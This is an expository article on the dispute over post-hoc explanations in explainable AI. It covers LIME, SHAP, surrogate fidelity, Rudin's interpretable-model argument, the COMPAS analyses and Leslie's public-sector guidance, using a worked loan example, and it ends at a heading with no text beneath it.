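# Fidelity and completeness in explainable AI: the dispute over post-hoc explanations

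## What post-hoc explanations are, and what fidelity and completeness mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. Much of the field produces post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that someone constructs afterwards by means other than reading the model's own workings. Such an account is nearly always simpler than the model, so it leaves things out, and it may also misstate how the model arrived at its output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read directly. David Leslie, who writes on AI ethics, also considers the gap between explanation and computation a defect. The philosopher John Zerilli (2022),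 in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends the simple accounts. He argues that an explanation need not be exhaustive if its purpose is to let someone assess whether a decision was justified.

Participants in the dispute use the same few terms, but some of these have more than one meaning. An invented loan decision helps to distinguish the meanings. A lender's model refuses anyone with two or more missed payments. It also refuses anyone who has an income below 20,000 and has spent under a year at their address. It approves everyone else. One applicant has three missed payments, an income of 15,000 and six months at her address, so both rules apply and the lender turns her down.

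Suppose the lender tells her, "You missed payments." That is true, and the missed payments were enough to get her application refused. But the explanation is incomplete, because she would still have been refused under the rule about income and address if she had paid on time. Now suppose the lender instead tells her, "Your income is low." Low income alone never causes a refusal under this model, though many people would find it the more natural reason.

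Fidelity, which other writers call faithfulness, realism or soundness, is how correctly an explanation reports what the model does. Completeness is how much of what produced the output the explanation covers. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) use the courtroom oath to distinguish the two. They say a correct explanation gives "nothing but the truth" and a complete one gives "the whole truth". They also warn against judging correctness by plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is. If a model has learned nonsense from bad data, a faithful explanation of it will look wrong, and a reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

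### Black boxes and readable models

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. According to Rudin, this can be because the function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. The loan model has only two rules, so only secrecy could make it a black box. Image classifiers are opaque even to their owners. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular network that has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Anyone with the file can inspect every parameter and still not know why the network labelled a picture "dog".

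An inherently interpretable model is simple or constrained enough in form for people to follow how it reaches each output. Rudin thinks no single definition will fit every field. For tables of meaningful data, a common constraint is sparsity, which means using few variables. Elsewhere, the constraint may be that a risk score can only rise as some input rises. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a more detailed, three-part test. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it and work out its output by hand. It is decomposable if its parts, such as individual weights, make sense separately, and algorithmically transparent if people can inspect the mathematical route from input to output. The loan model passes all three parts. A decision tree with thousands of branches would fail the first, so interpretability is a matter of degree that depends on a model's size as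 well as its type.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives further information about the model, but notes that the distinction is not absolute. Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sort explanations into feature attributions, which score each input's contribution to the output; surrogate models, which are simple models fitted to imitate the black box; examples, including counterfactuals; higher-level concepts found inside the model; and explanations in ordinary language.

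Post-hoc explanations can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the decision to refuse a particular applicant, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods. Most of the methods explained single predictions, and feature importance was the most common type of explanation. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both explain single predictions in terms of feature importance.

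### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to feed inputs to the model and collect its outputs. LIME is based on the idea that a model may behave simply near a single case even if it is far too complicated to summarize as a whole.

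LIME begins by redescribing the case as a list of components that can be on or off. For a text these are words, present or absent; for an image, patches of similar pixels, left alone or greyed out. For the loan, let "on" mean the applicant's actual value and "off" mean the value of a reference applicant whom the model approves: no missed payments, an income of 40,000, five years at the address. LIME then makes up variants of the case by switching components off at random, runs the black box on each variant and records the result. Variants that resemble the original count for more. Finally it fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few components, to the recorded results. In symbols, LIME looks for

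$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on variants weighted by their closeness $\pi_x$ to the case $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In practice the user sets a maximum number of components.

With three components, the loan application has only eight variants, so the fit can be done by hand. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. Each variant is used once, and its weight halves with every component switched off. The best-fitting weighted sum starts from a constant of 0.15 and adds 0.56 for the missed payments, 0.22 for the income and 0.22 for the address. The ranking is sensible, but a sum of separate weights cannot show that income and address matter only as a pair. If the user allows only one component, the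 explanation keeps only the missed payments, and the applicant hears "You missed payments", the incomplete explanation from before.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the fit on the sampled variants and showing that estimate to the user. They also stressed that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. A feature that matters for this applicant may hardly matter across the whole population, and vice versa.

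### SHAP: an output shared among the inputs

The weights in the LIME fit also add up to the wrong total. Together with the constant, they sum to 1.15, although the model's output for this applicant is exactly 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, traced such mismatches to LIME's users choosing the weighting and the penalty by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's average output and its output for the case at hand.

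Suppose 100 people apply for the loan. Twenty have incomes below 20,000, and the model refuses 14 of them. It refuses 4 of the other 80, so the average output is 0.18. The applicant's output is 1, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.82 among her details. It reveals them one at a time and measures how much each one changes the expected output. If her low income is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0.18 to 0.70, because the model refuses 14 of the 20 people with low incomes. Revealing her missed payments next raises it by 0.30, to 1, and her address then adds nothing. But if her missed payments are revealed first, they account for the whole 0.82 and the other details add nothing.

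Because the order matters, SHAP averages over every possible order. Completing that average requires more facts about the 100 applicants, so the table below starts from the approved reference applicant instead. Each row shows which detail turned the approval into a refusal when it was switched from the reference value to the applicant's own.

| Order of switching | Missed payments | Income | Address |
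|---|---|---|---|
| payments, income, address | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| payments, address, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| income, payments, address | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| income, address, payments | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| address, payments, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| address, income, payments | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

The shares now sum to exactly 1. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and write it as

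$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the starting value and each $\phi_i$ is the share of one input present in the case. They add two further requirements. An input that is missing from the case gets no share, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. Among all methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, they prove, only the Shapley values meet all three. They also show that LIME's regression will return these values if the user swaps in a particular weighting, which forces the fitted sum to match the black box exactly at both the starting point and the case itself.

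The proof establishes how to divide the payout once someone has defined what it means for an input to be unknown, and that definition affects the shares. When low income came first in the calculation over 100 people, it was credited with 0.52, although low income alone never causes a refusal. Part of that credit reflects other things that tend to be true of low earners in this population. Exact computation is also slow because the number of combinations doubles with every added input. Practical versions of SHAP therefore rely on sampling and often assume that the inputs are independent, which may well be false for inputs such as income and missed payments.

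### Agreement in outputs without fidelity to the computation

LIME builds a surrogate for the neighbourhood of one case, while a global surrogate imitates the black box everywhere. A global surrogate is usually graded by how often it agrees with the black box. For example, on the same 100 applicants, the surrogate "refuse if income is below 20,000" refuses all 20 low earners, and the model refuses 14 of them. The surrogate approves the other 80, and the model approves 76 of them, so the two agree on 90 of the 100 applicants.

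The surrogate's 90% score is only eight points above what a surrogate that approved everyone would get. A bigger problem is that it uses a rule the model does not contain. It correctly predicts the applicant's refusal but gives the wrong reason. If she took that reason as advice and found a job paying 25,000, the surrogate would predict an approval, but the lender would refuse her again over the missed payments. The surrogate would also wrongly predict a refusal for a low earner with a clean record and ten years at one address, whose loan the lender would approve.

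A surrogate that agrees with the model more often can still misdescribe how the model works. If the 18 refused applicants happened to be the only renters among the 100, "Refuse renters" would match the model every time, even though the model receives no information about renting. Rudin gives the example of models that predict re-arrest. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, race is correlated with both, so a surrogate that refers to race could imitate the predictions fairly well. A defendant who read it would be misled about how the model works.

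"Fidelity" is ambiguous. Fidelity to outputs means that the explanation and the model give the same answers. Fidelity to the computation means that the explanation describes the features and steps the model uses. Fidelity to outputs is much easier to check, because it only requires running the surrogate and the original model on the same inputs, and research has focused on it. Dembinsky and colleagues found 34 sources proposing measures of surrogates' fidelity to outputs and 3 proposing measures of their fidelity to the computation. These counts don't show how well either kind of measure works.

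### The senses of "completeness"

Zerilli calls an explanation complete if it is exhaustive, meaning that it reveals the system's inner workings. His dispute with Rudin is about completeness in this sense. For the loan model, a complete explanation is the two rules. For a neural network, it would run to millions of numbers. Gilpin and colleagues observe that such an explanation can always be given in principle by publishing every parameter and operation. Nobody could use it, which is why they describe completeness and interpretability as being in tension.

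Gilpin and colleagues also require a complete explanation to describe the system's operation accurately, and they consider it more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations. This merges completeness with fidelity, but the loan example shows why the two are better kept separate. "You missed payments" is faithful but incomplete, while a long, detailed account of the wrong rules would cover a great deal and be false throughout. Nauta and colleagues divide completeness into how much of the model's inner reasoning an explanation describes and how much of the model's output it accounts for. A global surrogate trained only to copy predictions can account for the outputs very well without describing any of the reasoning.

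"Completeness" also has a narrow technical sense. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, present integrated gradients, a feature attribution method for neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. They call an attribution complete if the features' shares sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. This is the same rule as local accuracy in SHAP. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives "efficiency" as another name for it, and "completeness" is still used in this sense, for example in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

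An attribution can satisfy completeness and still leave open most of what a person would want to know. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the 1, while the Shapley method attributes half to each number. Both attributions sum to the output, and the researchers concede that preferring one over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

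In the loan example, a second lender might refuse people only if they have missed two or more payments and also have either an income below 20,000 or less than a year at their address. It would also refuse the applicant. Working through the six orders again gives the same shares as before: 2/3 for the missed payments, 1/6 for the income and 1/6 for the address. Yet paying on time would have won her the loan only from the second lender. The attributions are complete in the technical sense for both lenders, but she cannot tell from them which one she is dealing with.

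### What people want explanations for

How much these shortfalls matter depends on the use. Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned largely with trust, and distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. A doctor who sees which symptoms counted towards a diagnosis of flu can check them against her own knowledge and accept or reject the prediction. A merely plausible explanation does harm here because it raises trust that the model may not deserve. Gilpin and colleagues call it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand the description's limits.

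An explanation used to find a model's faults can be less complete, because one suspicious feature is enough to start an investigation, provided the model really uses it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The researchers also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was a strong predictor of the diagnosis, an error that would be very hard to spot from the predictions alone.

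Someone who wants to contest a decision needs more. If the applicant's missed payments were a bank's clerical error, she could have the record corrected, apply again and still be rejected under the rule on income and address, which nobody had told her about. A counterfactual explanation would help her by stating what would have had to be different for the decision to change: fewer than two missed payments, together with either an income of at least 20,000 or at least a year at the address. This explanation is short and true of the model, but omits everything about how the lender's software carries out the calculation.

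The remaining use is to assess whether a decision was justified, which Zerilli takes to be the concern of most research in the field. An explanation given for this purpose may be called a justifying explanation, even if it shows that the decision was unjustified. Anyone judging the lender would want to know that it refuses people for missed payments and for low income combined with a recent move, and could then ask whether those grounds are fair. Rudin and Zerilli disagree about whether a post-hoc explanation can be relied on to give the grounds for a decision when nobody can read the model and check.

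## Rudin's case for interpretable models instead of explanations

Rudin thinks nobody should rely on a post-hoc explanation to learn the grounds for a high-stakes decision, such as one about bail, credit or medical treatment. She mostly uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, though she also criticizes saliency maps and counterfactuals. She has little objection to using black boxes to place advertisements.

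People accept surrogates largely because they believe that only a complex model can predict well. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and says she has yet to encounter a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. If she were wrong, her other objections to explanations would still apply, but courts and lenders would have to weigh them against the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model.

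### Explanations that misreport the model

Rudin's central objection is that explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, she argues, it is wrong 10% of the time and readers cannot tell when, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Even near-total agreement would not show that the explanation and the model use the same features, which she thinks journalists overlooked when they analysed COMPAS.

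COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the calculation secret. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a regression on 6,172 defendants that predicted who would get a medium or high score instead of a low one. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the degree of the charge and later re-arrest. Rudin treats this regression as a surrogate for COMPAS, and argues that ProPublica wrongly concluded that COMPAS used race because the surrogate did.

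Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. Its documentation describes a weighted sum, in which each extra year of age should lower the score by the same amount. People with no criminal history before their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, so a plot of those lowest scores against age should be a straight line. Instead, the line curved, with the raw score falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS need not depend on race. If one group of defendants is younger than the other, a regression that gets the age curve wrong can make part of the effect of age look like an effect of race.

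Rudin's reading of ProPublica is harsher than the record supports. ProPublica told its readers that race was not among the 137 questions behind the score. Its regression included later re-arrest, which could not have been known when the score was calculated, so the regression was almost certainly not meant to reproduce that calculation. It also sorted defendants into three age bands rather than treating age as linear, as Rudin and colleagues say it did, though the bands may still be too coarse to follow the curve. But ProPublica claimed that its test "isolated the effect of race", which invites the inference Rudin objects to.

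ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on the regression. Among defendants who were not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of the white defendants. Rudin and colleagues respond to this finding separately by showing that a model using only age is as unfair by the same measure. They also admit that their reconstruction of COMPAS cannot be verified by outsiders. The episode is good evidence that a regression on a secret score's outputs cannot establish which features the score uses, whether the analysis is theirs or ProPublica's.

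### Explanations that leave out too much

Rudin also argues that an explanation can be correct and still omit so much that it makes no sense. Her example is the saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier's output. She shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although one is supposed to explain the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. They show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

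Researchers often publish only the saliency map for the correct label. A reader who sees the dog's outline highlighted next to the word "husky" will probably find that reassuring, but the map could look the same even if the network were wrong every time.

Rudin acknowledges that labelling dogs is a low-stakes task, and she only asserts that similar arguments apply to other methods. The LIME weights for the loan give her some support, because they did not show that income and address matter only as a pair.

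But an explanation's omissions do less harm when the aim is to find a fault. A map that shows only which parts of an image a network uses is enough to reveal that it uses the wrong ones. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of equipment, not disease. She says this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model".

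### Outside information and mistyped inputs

Decision-makers often have relevant information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge is supposed to consider alongside the score. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A readable model would show them that the factor is missing, but so would a one-line notice, so this part of the objection calls for disclosure rather than a fully readable model. Judges would still have to decide how far an unusually brutal crime should raise a score of 4, which is harder. Seeing how many points each prior offence adds would give them a basis for comparison that the score alone does not provide.

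Rudin's last objection is that a black box with an explanation attached complicates the decision process, and people make mistakes in complicated processes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. She calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. The figure is about 73% if the errors are independent. She contrasts COMPAS with a list of three if-then rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from the Broward County data. The rules need only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so the same error rate would affect about 3% of cases.

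Such mistakes can keep people in prison. Rudin cites a 2017 *New York Times* article by Wexler for cases of people wrongly denied parole. In a talk covered in AIhub's *aaai2022 invited talk cynthia rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022), she said that typing the wrong number into a black box had led to bad parole decisions. Rudin and colleagues refer to documented cases of people who received incorrect COMPAS scores because their criminal history data were wrong, and who could not correct the score after the decision.

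An explanation might help a prisoner in this position if it listed the mistyped entry among the main reasons for his score. If it listed only the top five factors and the error was in the sixth, he would not see the mistake there. Even a prisoner who found the error could not show that it had changed the outcome unless someone recalculated the score with the correct value. That requires access to the software but not an understanding of how it works.

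Typing errors are therefore mainly an argument against secrecy and long questionnaires. Rudin herself says that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if Northpointe published it. Rudin and colleagues also mention that data errors have affected transparent scoring systems, and in at least one case led to the release of a dangerous person who committed a murder while on bail. A post-hoc explanation adds a different burden, because anyone who suspects a fault has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

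### Her two proposed rules

Rudin thinks black boxes persist partly because secrecy is profitable. A company can license COMPAS, but it would struggle to sell three rules that a judge could memorize. The company also loses nothing when an incorrect input lengthens someone's sentence. She suggests two possible mandates to change these incentives.

Rudin's stronger proposal would bar organizations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". The weaker one would require organizations that introduce black box models to report the accuracy of interpretable modelling methods.

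The stronger rule allows a black box only where no interpretable model performs as well, but Rudin does not say how close two models' performance must be to count as equal. The organization that makes the black box is responsible for complying, and she suggests that selling one when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. She concedes that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

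The weaker rule would leave the choice with the organization but require it to try an interpretable model. If it tried carelessly, others could criticize the result. Neither rule covers what a person should be told when a black box remains in use. Anyone who wants to explain the model in those cases still has to answer Rudin's claim that the explanation must be wrong.

### Does every explanation have to be wrong?

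Suppose a simpler model $g$ is meant to explain a black box $f$. Rudin argues that if $g$ gives the same output as $f$ for every input, an organization can use $g$ instead of $f$, and that if their outputs differ for some inputs, $g$ explains $f$ incorrectly for those inputs.

For explanations of a whole model, the argument holds. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Writing this length as $K$, the result is

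$$K(g) < K(f) \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

The theorem holds because, if $g$ matched $f$ everywhere, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not have needed a longer one. The theorem concerns the function, not the size of the file. A network with millions of parameters might compute a function with a short description, in which case an exact and simple account exists and Rudin would say to deploy that account. The theorem does not establish how many inputs $g$ gets wrong, or which ones. Rao also shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate in its own region.

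A statement about one decision need not be a model of $f$ at all. The lender from the earlier example could tell the applicant, "You have three missed payments, and we refuse everyone with two or more." If $R$ is the set of people with two or more missed payments, this says that she belongs to $R$ and that

$$f(x) = \text{refuse} \quad \text{for every } x \in R$$

Both claims are exactly true. The statement leaves out the rule about income and address, but it covers only people in $R$, so it is not wrong about anyone else. It is much simpler than the whole model and still true, so the dilemma does not apply to it.

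Rudin accepts incomplete explanations from interpretable models, as long as the reason given is one the model actually used. In an appendix, she imagines a lender with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. The lender need only show the client one rule that applies to her, which Rudin calls "a defining reason" for the denial. With a readable model, anyone with access can look up that reason.

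### Errors on the case being explained

Nobody can look up how a black box reached a decision, and a surrogate may be wrong about the person who asks for an explanation. The surrogate "refuse if income is below 20,000" agreed with the lender's model on 90 of 100 applicants. But the people who want explanations are mostly the 18 whom the model refused, and the surrogate approved 4 of them, an error rate of 22%.

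The lender can easily catch those four errors by running the surrogate on each case and not using it where it disagrees with the model. The other 14 refusals are more troubling because the surrogate and the model agree on them. The lender would tell all 14 people that their income was low. Under the real rules, low income is never the whole reason for a refusal, and it plays no part in the refusal of someone with missed payments and ten years at the same address. Rudin's inference from 90% agreement is too pessimistic about errors that show up as disagreement, but the agreement figure does not measure wrong reasons given when the outputs match.

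Rudin's own group has developed a way to check some reasons without reading the model. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) compares a person with a typical reference case and counts how many details have to change before the decision flips. In the loan example, giving the approved reference applicant the real applicant's missed payments is enough to produce a refusal, so the count in that direction is 1. In the other direction the count is 2, because the model approves the real applicant only after her missed payments and either her income or her address change to the reference values.

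Finding these numbers takes at most eight runs of the model, and the results are exactly true of its outputs on those eight combinations, whether or not anyone can read the model itself. Sun and colleagues say their measure is useful as a post-hoc method and report that many common models already decide most cases on a few factors. They prefer to train models so that such short explanations are available, but their method is still hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong.

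However, it supports only limited statements. The eight runs show that missed payments would lead the lender to refuse the reference applicant, but showing that it refuses everyone with missed payments would require checking every possible combination of income, address and the model's other inputs. An exact statement can also be useless. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024), a follow-up, gives the example of telling a 21-year-old that 15 years of credit history instead of 3 would have changed the decision. This is true of the model, but she would have had to start borrowing at six.

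Testing a general rule against past cases is only a partial check. Rudin and five co-authors did this for a credit model in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). For one applicant, their algorithm found a rule with two conditions, a risk estimate below 63 and a revolving debt burden above 73. The model had predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people in the data who met both. This perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm had searched those same data for rules without exceptions, and the next person to meet both conditions might be an exception. The researchers say that such rules "do not explain the global model's computations". In the loan example, "we refuse renters" would pass the same test if the 18 refused applicants were the only renters.

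Rudin also doubts that counterfactual explanations are sufficient, for a reason unrelated to fidelity. A lender might tell someone to cut her debt by $5,000 and increase her savings by half, when she would have found it easier to get a job paying $500 more a week. Both counterfactuals could be true of the model. The lender does not know which change would be easier for her, and she may not know herself until she tries. A readable model would let her compare the options, though a longer list of counterfactuals could give her much of the same help.

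### Her position since then

Rudin still rejects post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, but her group has become more explicit about how much a good explanation may leave out. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) call explanations of black boxes unsuitable for such decisions because they are often unfaithful, incomplete or misleading. They also write that a faithful explanation does not need to be "complete". The two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of completeness. They object that explanations of black boxes name a few variables without showing how the model used them, but they allow a lender to give one full reason and omit the others if it adds a notice that there may be more.

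They aim to let a company explain its decisions while keeping competitors from copying its model. In Rudin's earlier paper, even a simple formula counted as a black box if it was secret. Now the model can be interpretable to the company's staff and hidden from everyone else. A rejected applicant would be told a reason that really comes from the model, but she would have to take the lender's word for that. This differs considerably from the 2018 paper on COMPAS, which argued that fairness requires letting defendants and the public scrutinize the calculations.

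Zhong and colleagues also allow the lender to pad the reason with extra conditions. By their definition, an explanation is faithful if it contains every condition of some rule that the applicant meets, even if it also contains others. The lender could tell the applicant in our example, "You have two or more missed payments and less than a year at your address." This counts as faithful because everyone who fits that description is refused. She might reasonably conclude that staying at her address for a year would help, but it would not. They defend padding by arguing that the lender could split the rule in two without changing any decision. But this only shows that the outputs would match, and Rudin's objection to surrogates was that matching outputs isn't enough.

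Rudin (2025) clarifies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that her claim about accuracy applies to noisy problems, in which people with identical records can have different outcomes, as with loans and re-arrest. She grants that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. Her claim is still somewhat disputed for noisy problems, since *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that a black box was slightly more accurate than an interpretable model.

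Her policy position has barely changed. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she told a conference in April 2026 that nothing justifies defaulting to black boxes where outcomes are uncertain and interpretable models do equally well. One of her examples was a black box that predicted breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. Her team found that it relied heavily on asymmetry between the left and right breasts, and built a much simpler model around that feature. The simpler model performed nearly as well, so her stronger rule might not have required a hospital to switch to it if "the same level of performance" is read strictly.

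In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (August 2026), Rudin accepted black boxes where mistakes matter little and where a person can check the output afterwards, as when software outlines organs in a medical scan and a human corrects the outline. She also said that researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for them. Her stronger rule would then restrict language models in high-stakes work only if an interpretable model of another kind could do the same job equally well.

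## The view in official guidance: a simple explanation must rest on a faithful one

Regulators and public institutes have had to advise on what people should be told when an organization keeps its black box, a question Rudin's proposed rules do not settle. Their usual advice is to make the explanation as simple as the listener needs, while keeping a fuller, accurate account to support it. Leslie (2019) set out a detailed version of this advice for the UK public sector in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide published by the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI.

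Zerilli groups Leslie with Rudin as a critic of simplified explanations. Both worry about explanations that misrepresent the model, but Leslie's guide allows public bodies to use black boxes under certain conditions.

### Open as mathematics, but not in meaning

Anyone who has a model's file can check every step of its calculation, even for a network with a hundred million parameters. Leslie calls this the "mathematical glass box". But checking the calculation does not show why the model refused a particular applicant. Understanding the refusal requires what he calls a semantic explanation, an account of the role each part of the model plays in producing the output.

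His simplest case is a regression with one input, $y = a + bx + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random error. The coefficient $b$ has an obvious meaning, since it is the amount the prediction changes when $x$ rises by one. The model is also monotonic, meaning the prediction always moves in the same direction as $x$ rises. An employer who used such a model to hire people by exam score would never select a candidate over someone with a better score.

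Complex models lose these properties because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. The loan model is a mild case, since a low income changes its decision only for people who have moved recently and have fewer than two missed payments. When a model has thousands of such interactions, nobody can interpret a part of it on its own.

Leslie wants semantic explanations because he thinks the people affected should be able to treat the factors behind an output as reasons, and challenge the bad ones. This is close to Zerilli's view of what explanations are for. But Leslie also holds that people must understand a model's logic and inner workings before they can make sure it is safe and fair, which Zerilli denies. Leslie's position is attractive because it is of little use for a caseworker to judge whether the stated factors were good reasons for a decision if the model relied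 on other factors.

### His conditions for using a black box

Leslie tells teams to start with the context. They should ask how much harm the system could do, what explanations people in that sector expect, and how accurate and interpretable the existing system is. The last question gives them a baseline for judging whether a more complex model would be enough of an improvement to justify the loss of interpretability.

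They should then try interpretable methods such as decision trees, rule lists and regressions. Leslie expects these to do well when the data are well structured and experts can help design the model. He says the demand for transparency may make them "an overriding priority" in some sensitive settings. But he expects opaque methods to be the most effective for classifying images, recognizing speech or spotting anomalies in video.

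Under the guidance, a team may use a black box only if it has thoroughly considered the risks and concluded that it can use one responsibly in its case, and if it has supplementary tools that explain the model well enough to mitigate those risks. Before choosing a tool, the team should ask whether the tool would help staff exercise judgment, whether affected people would understand the outcome, and how the tool might mislead them. The team should then write a plan that states which explanations it will produce, at what stage, and who is responsible.

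Leslie acknowledges the tools' faults in the guide. Surrogate models can misrepresent some regions of the original model. LIME has no settled way to decide which variants count as close to the case being explained, and a small change in that choice can produce a very different explanation. Leslie also objects to SHAP's assumption that inputs are independent. Counterfactuals give people something to act on but reveal little about harmful combinations of features deep inside the model.

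Leslie is more hopeful about anchors, a later method by LIME's creators that explains a prediction with a high-precision rule. "Two or more missed payments" would be an anchor for the loan refusal. Unlike a list of weights, an anchor shows which cases the explanation covers.

Rudin would accept most of this criticism, and like Leslie, she wants organizations to look for an interpretable model first. But she concludes that nobody should rely on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, while Leslie says teams should choose them carefully and be open about their limits. His advice is more permissive than hers when an interpretable model would perform equally well, because he recommends that model without proposing to ban the alternative.

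When no interpretable model performs as well as the black box, Leslie is stricter than Rudin. Rudin's stronger rule would allow the black box without requiring an explanation, but Leslie's second condition would still apply. It is unclear how much that condition demands, because the tools need only be "reasonably sufficient" and the team that wants to use the system decides whether they are.

Leslie's examples suggest that the answer varies by field. He thinks a physician using a system that detects cancer from features of scans that a trained radiologist cannot see mainly needs evidence that the system is safe and its results are reproducible. Another system predicts which children are at risk. Its designers may have used removal from the home as a stand-in for serious mistreatment, and chosen inputs that reflect social judgments. Leslie thinks staff must also explain those choices, because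 people built them into the model. His general rule is that the more human choices go into a system, the more its users have to explain when it affects someone.

### Simple explanations with more detail available

Leslie recommends writing the basic explanation for the most disadvantaged people the system affects. They and their advocates should also be able to open the more technical presentation that staff see, subject to limits that protect confidential information and stop people from gaming the system. The technical detail matters, for example, when a tool reports risk from 1 to 10, because two people who both score 9 may differ more in actual probability than someone who scores 1 and someone who scores 4. Leslie therefore wants the explanation to include the probabilities behind the scores.

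Gilpin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because they object to simplifying explanations to win trust. They cite Herman's warning that people tend to rate simple explanations more highly, so researchers who rely on such ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They consider optimizing an explanation to hide a system's undesirable features even worse. They recommend letting users ask for more detail and judging an explanation method across its whole range, from its most interpretable output to its most complete.

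The loan example illustrates such a curve. In the earlier LIME fit, an explanation limited to the missed payments accounts for 45% of the variation in the model's answers on the eight weighted variants. Adding income raises this to 53%, and adding the address raises it to 60%. The curve stops there because separate weights cannot express the paired rule on income and address. The model's two written rules account for 100% and are hardly longer than three weights, which a comparison of one-item explanations would not show.

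Gilpin and colleagues include accuracy in "completeness", so a low position on the curve could mean that an explanation is short or that it is false. A regulator would want to treat these two faults very differently. The percentages in the loan example measure only fidelity to outputs.

### Why explanations should not aim to convince

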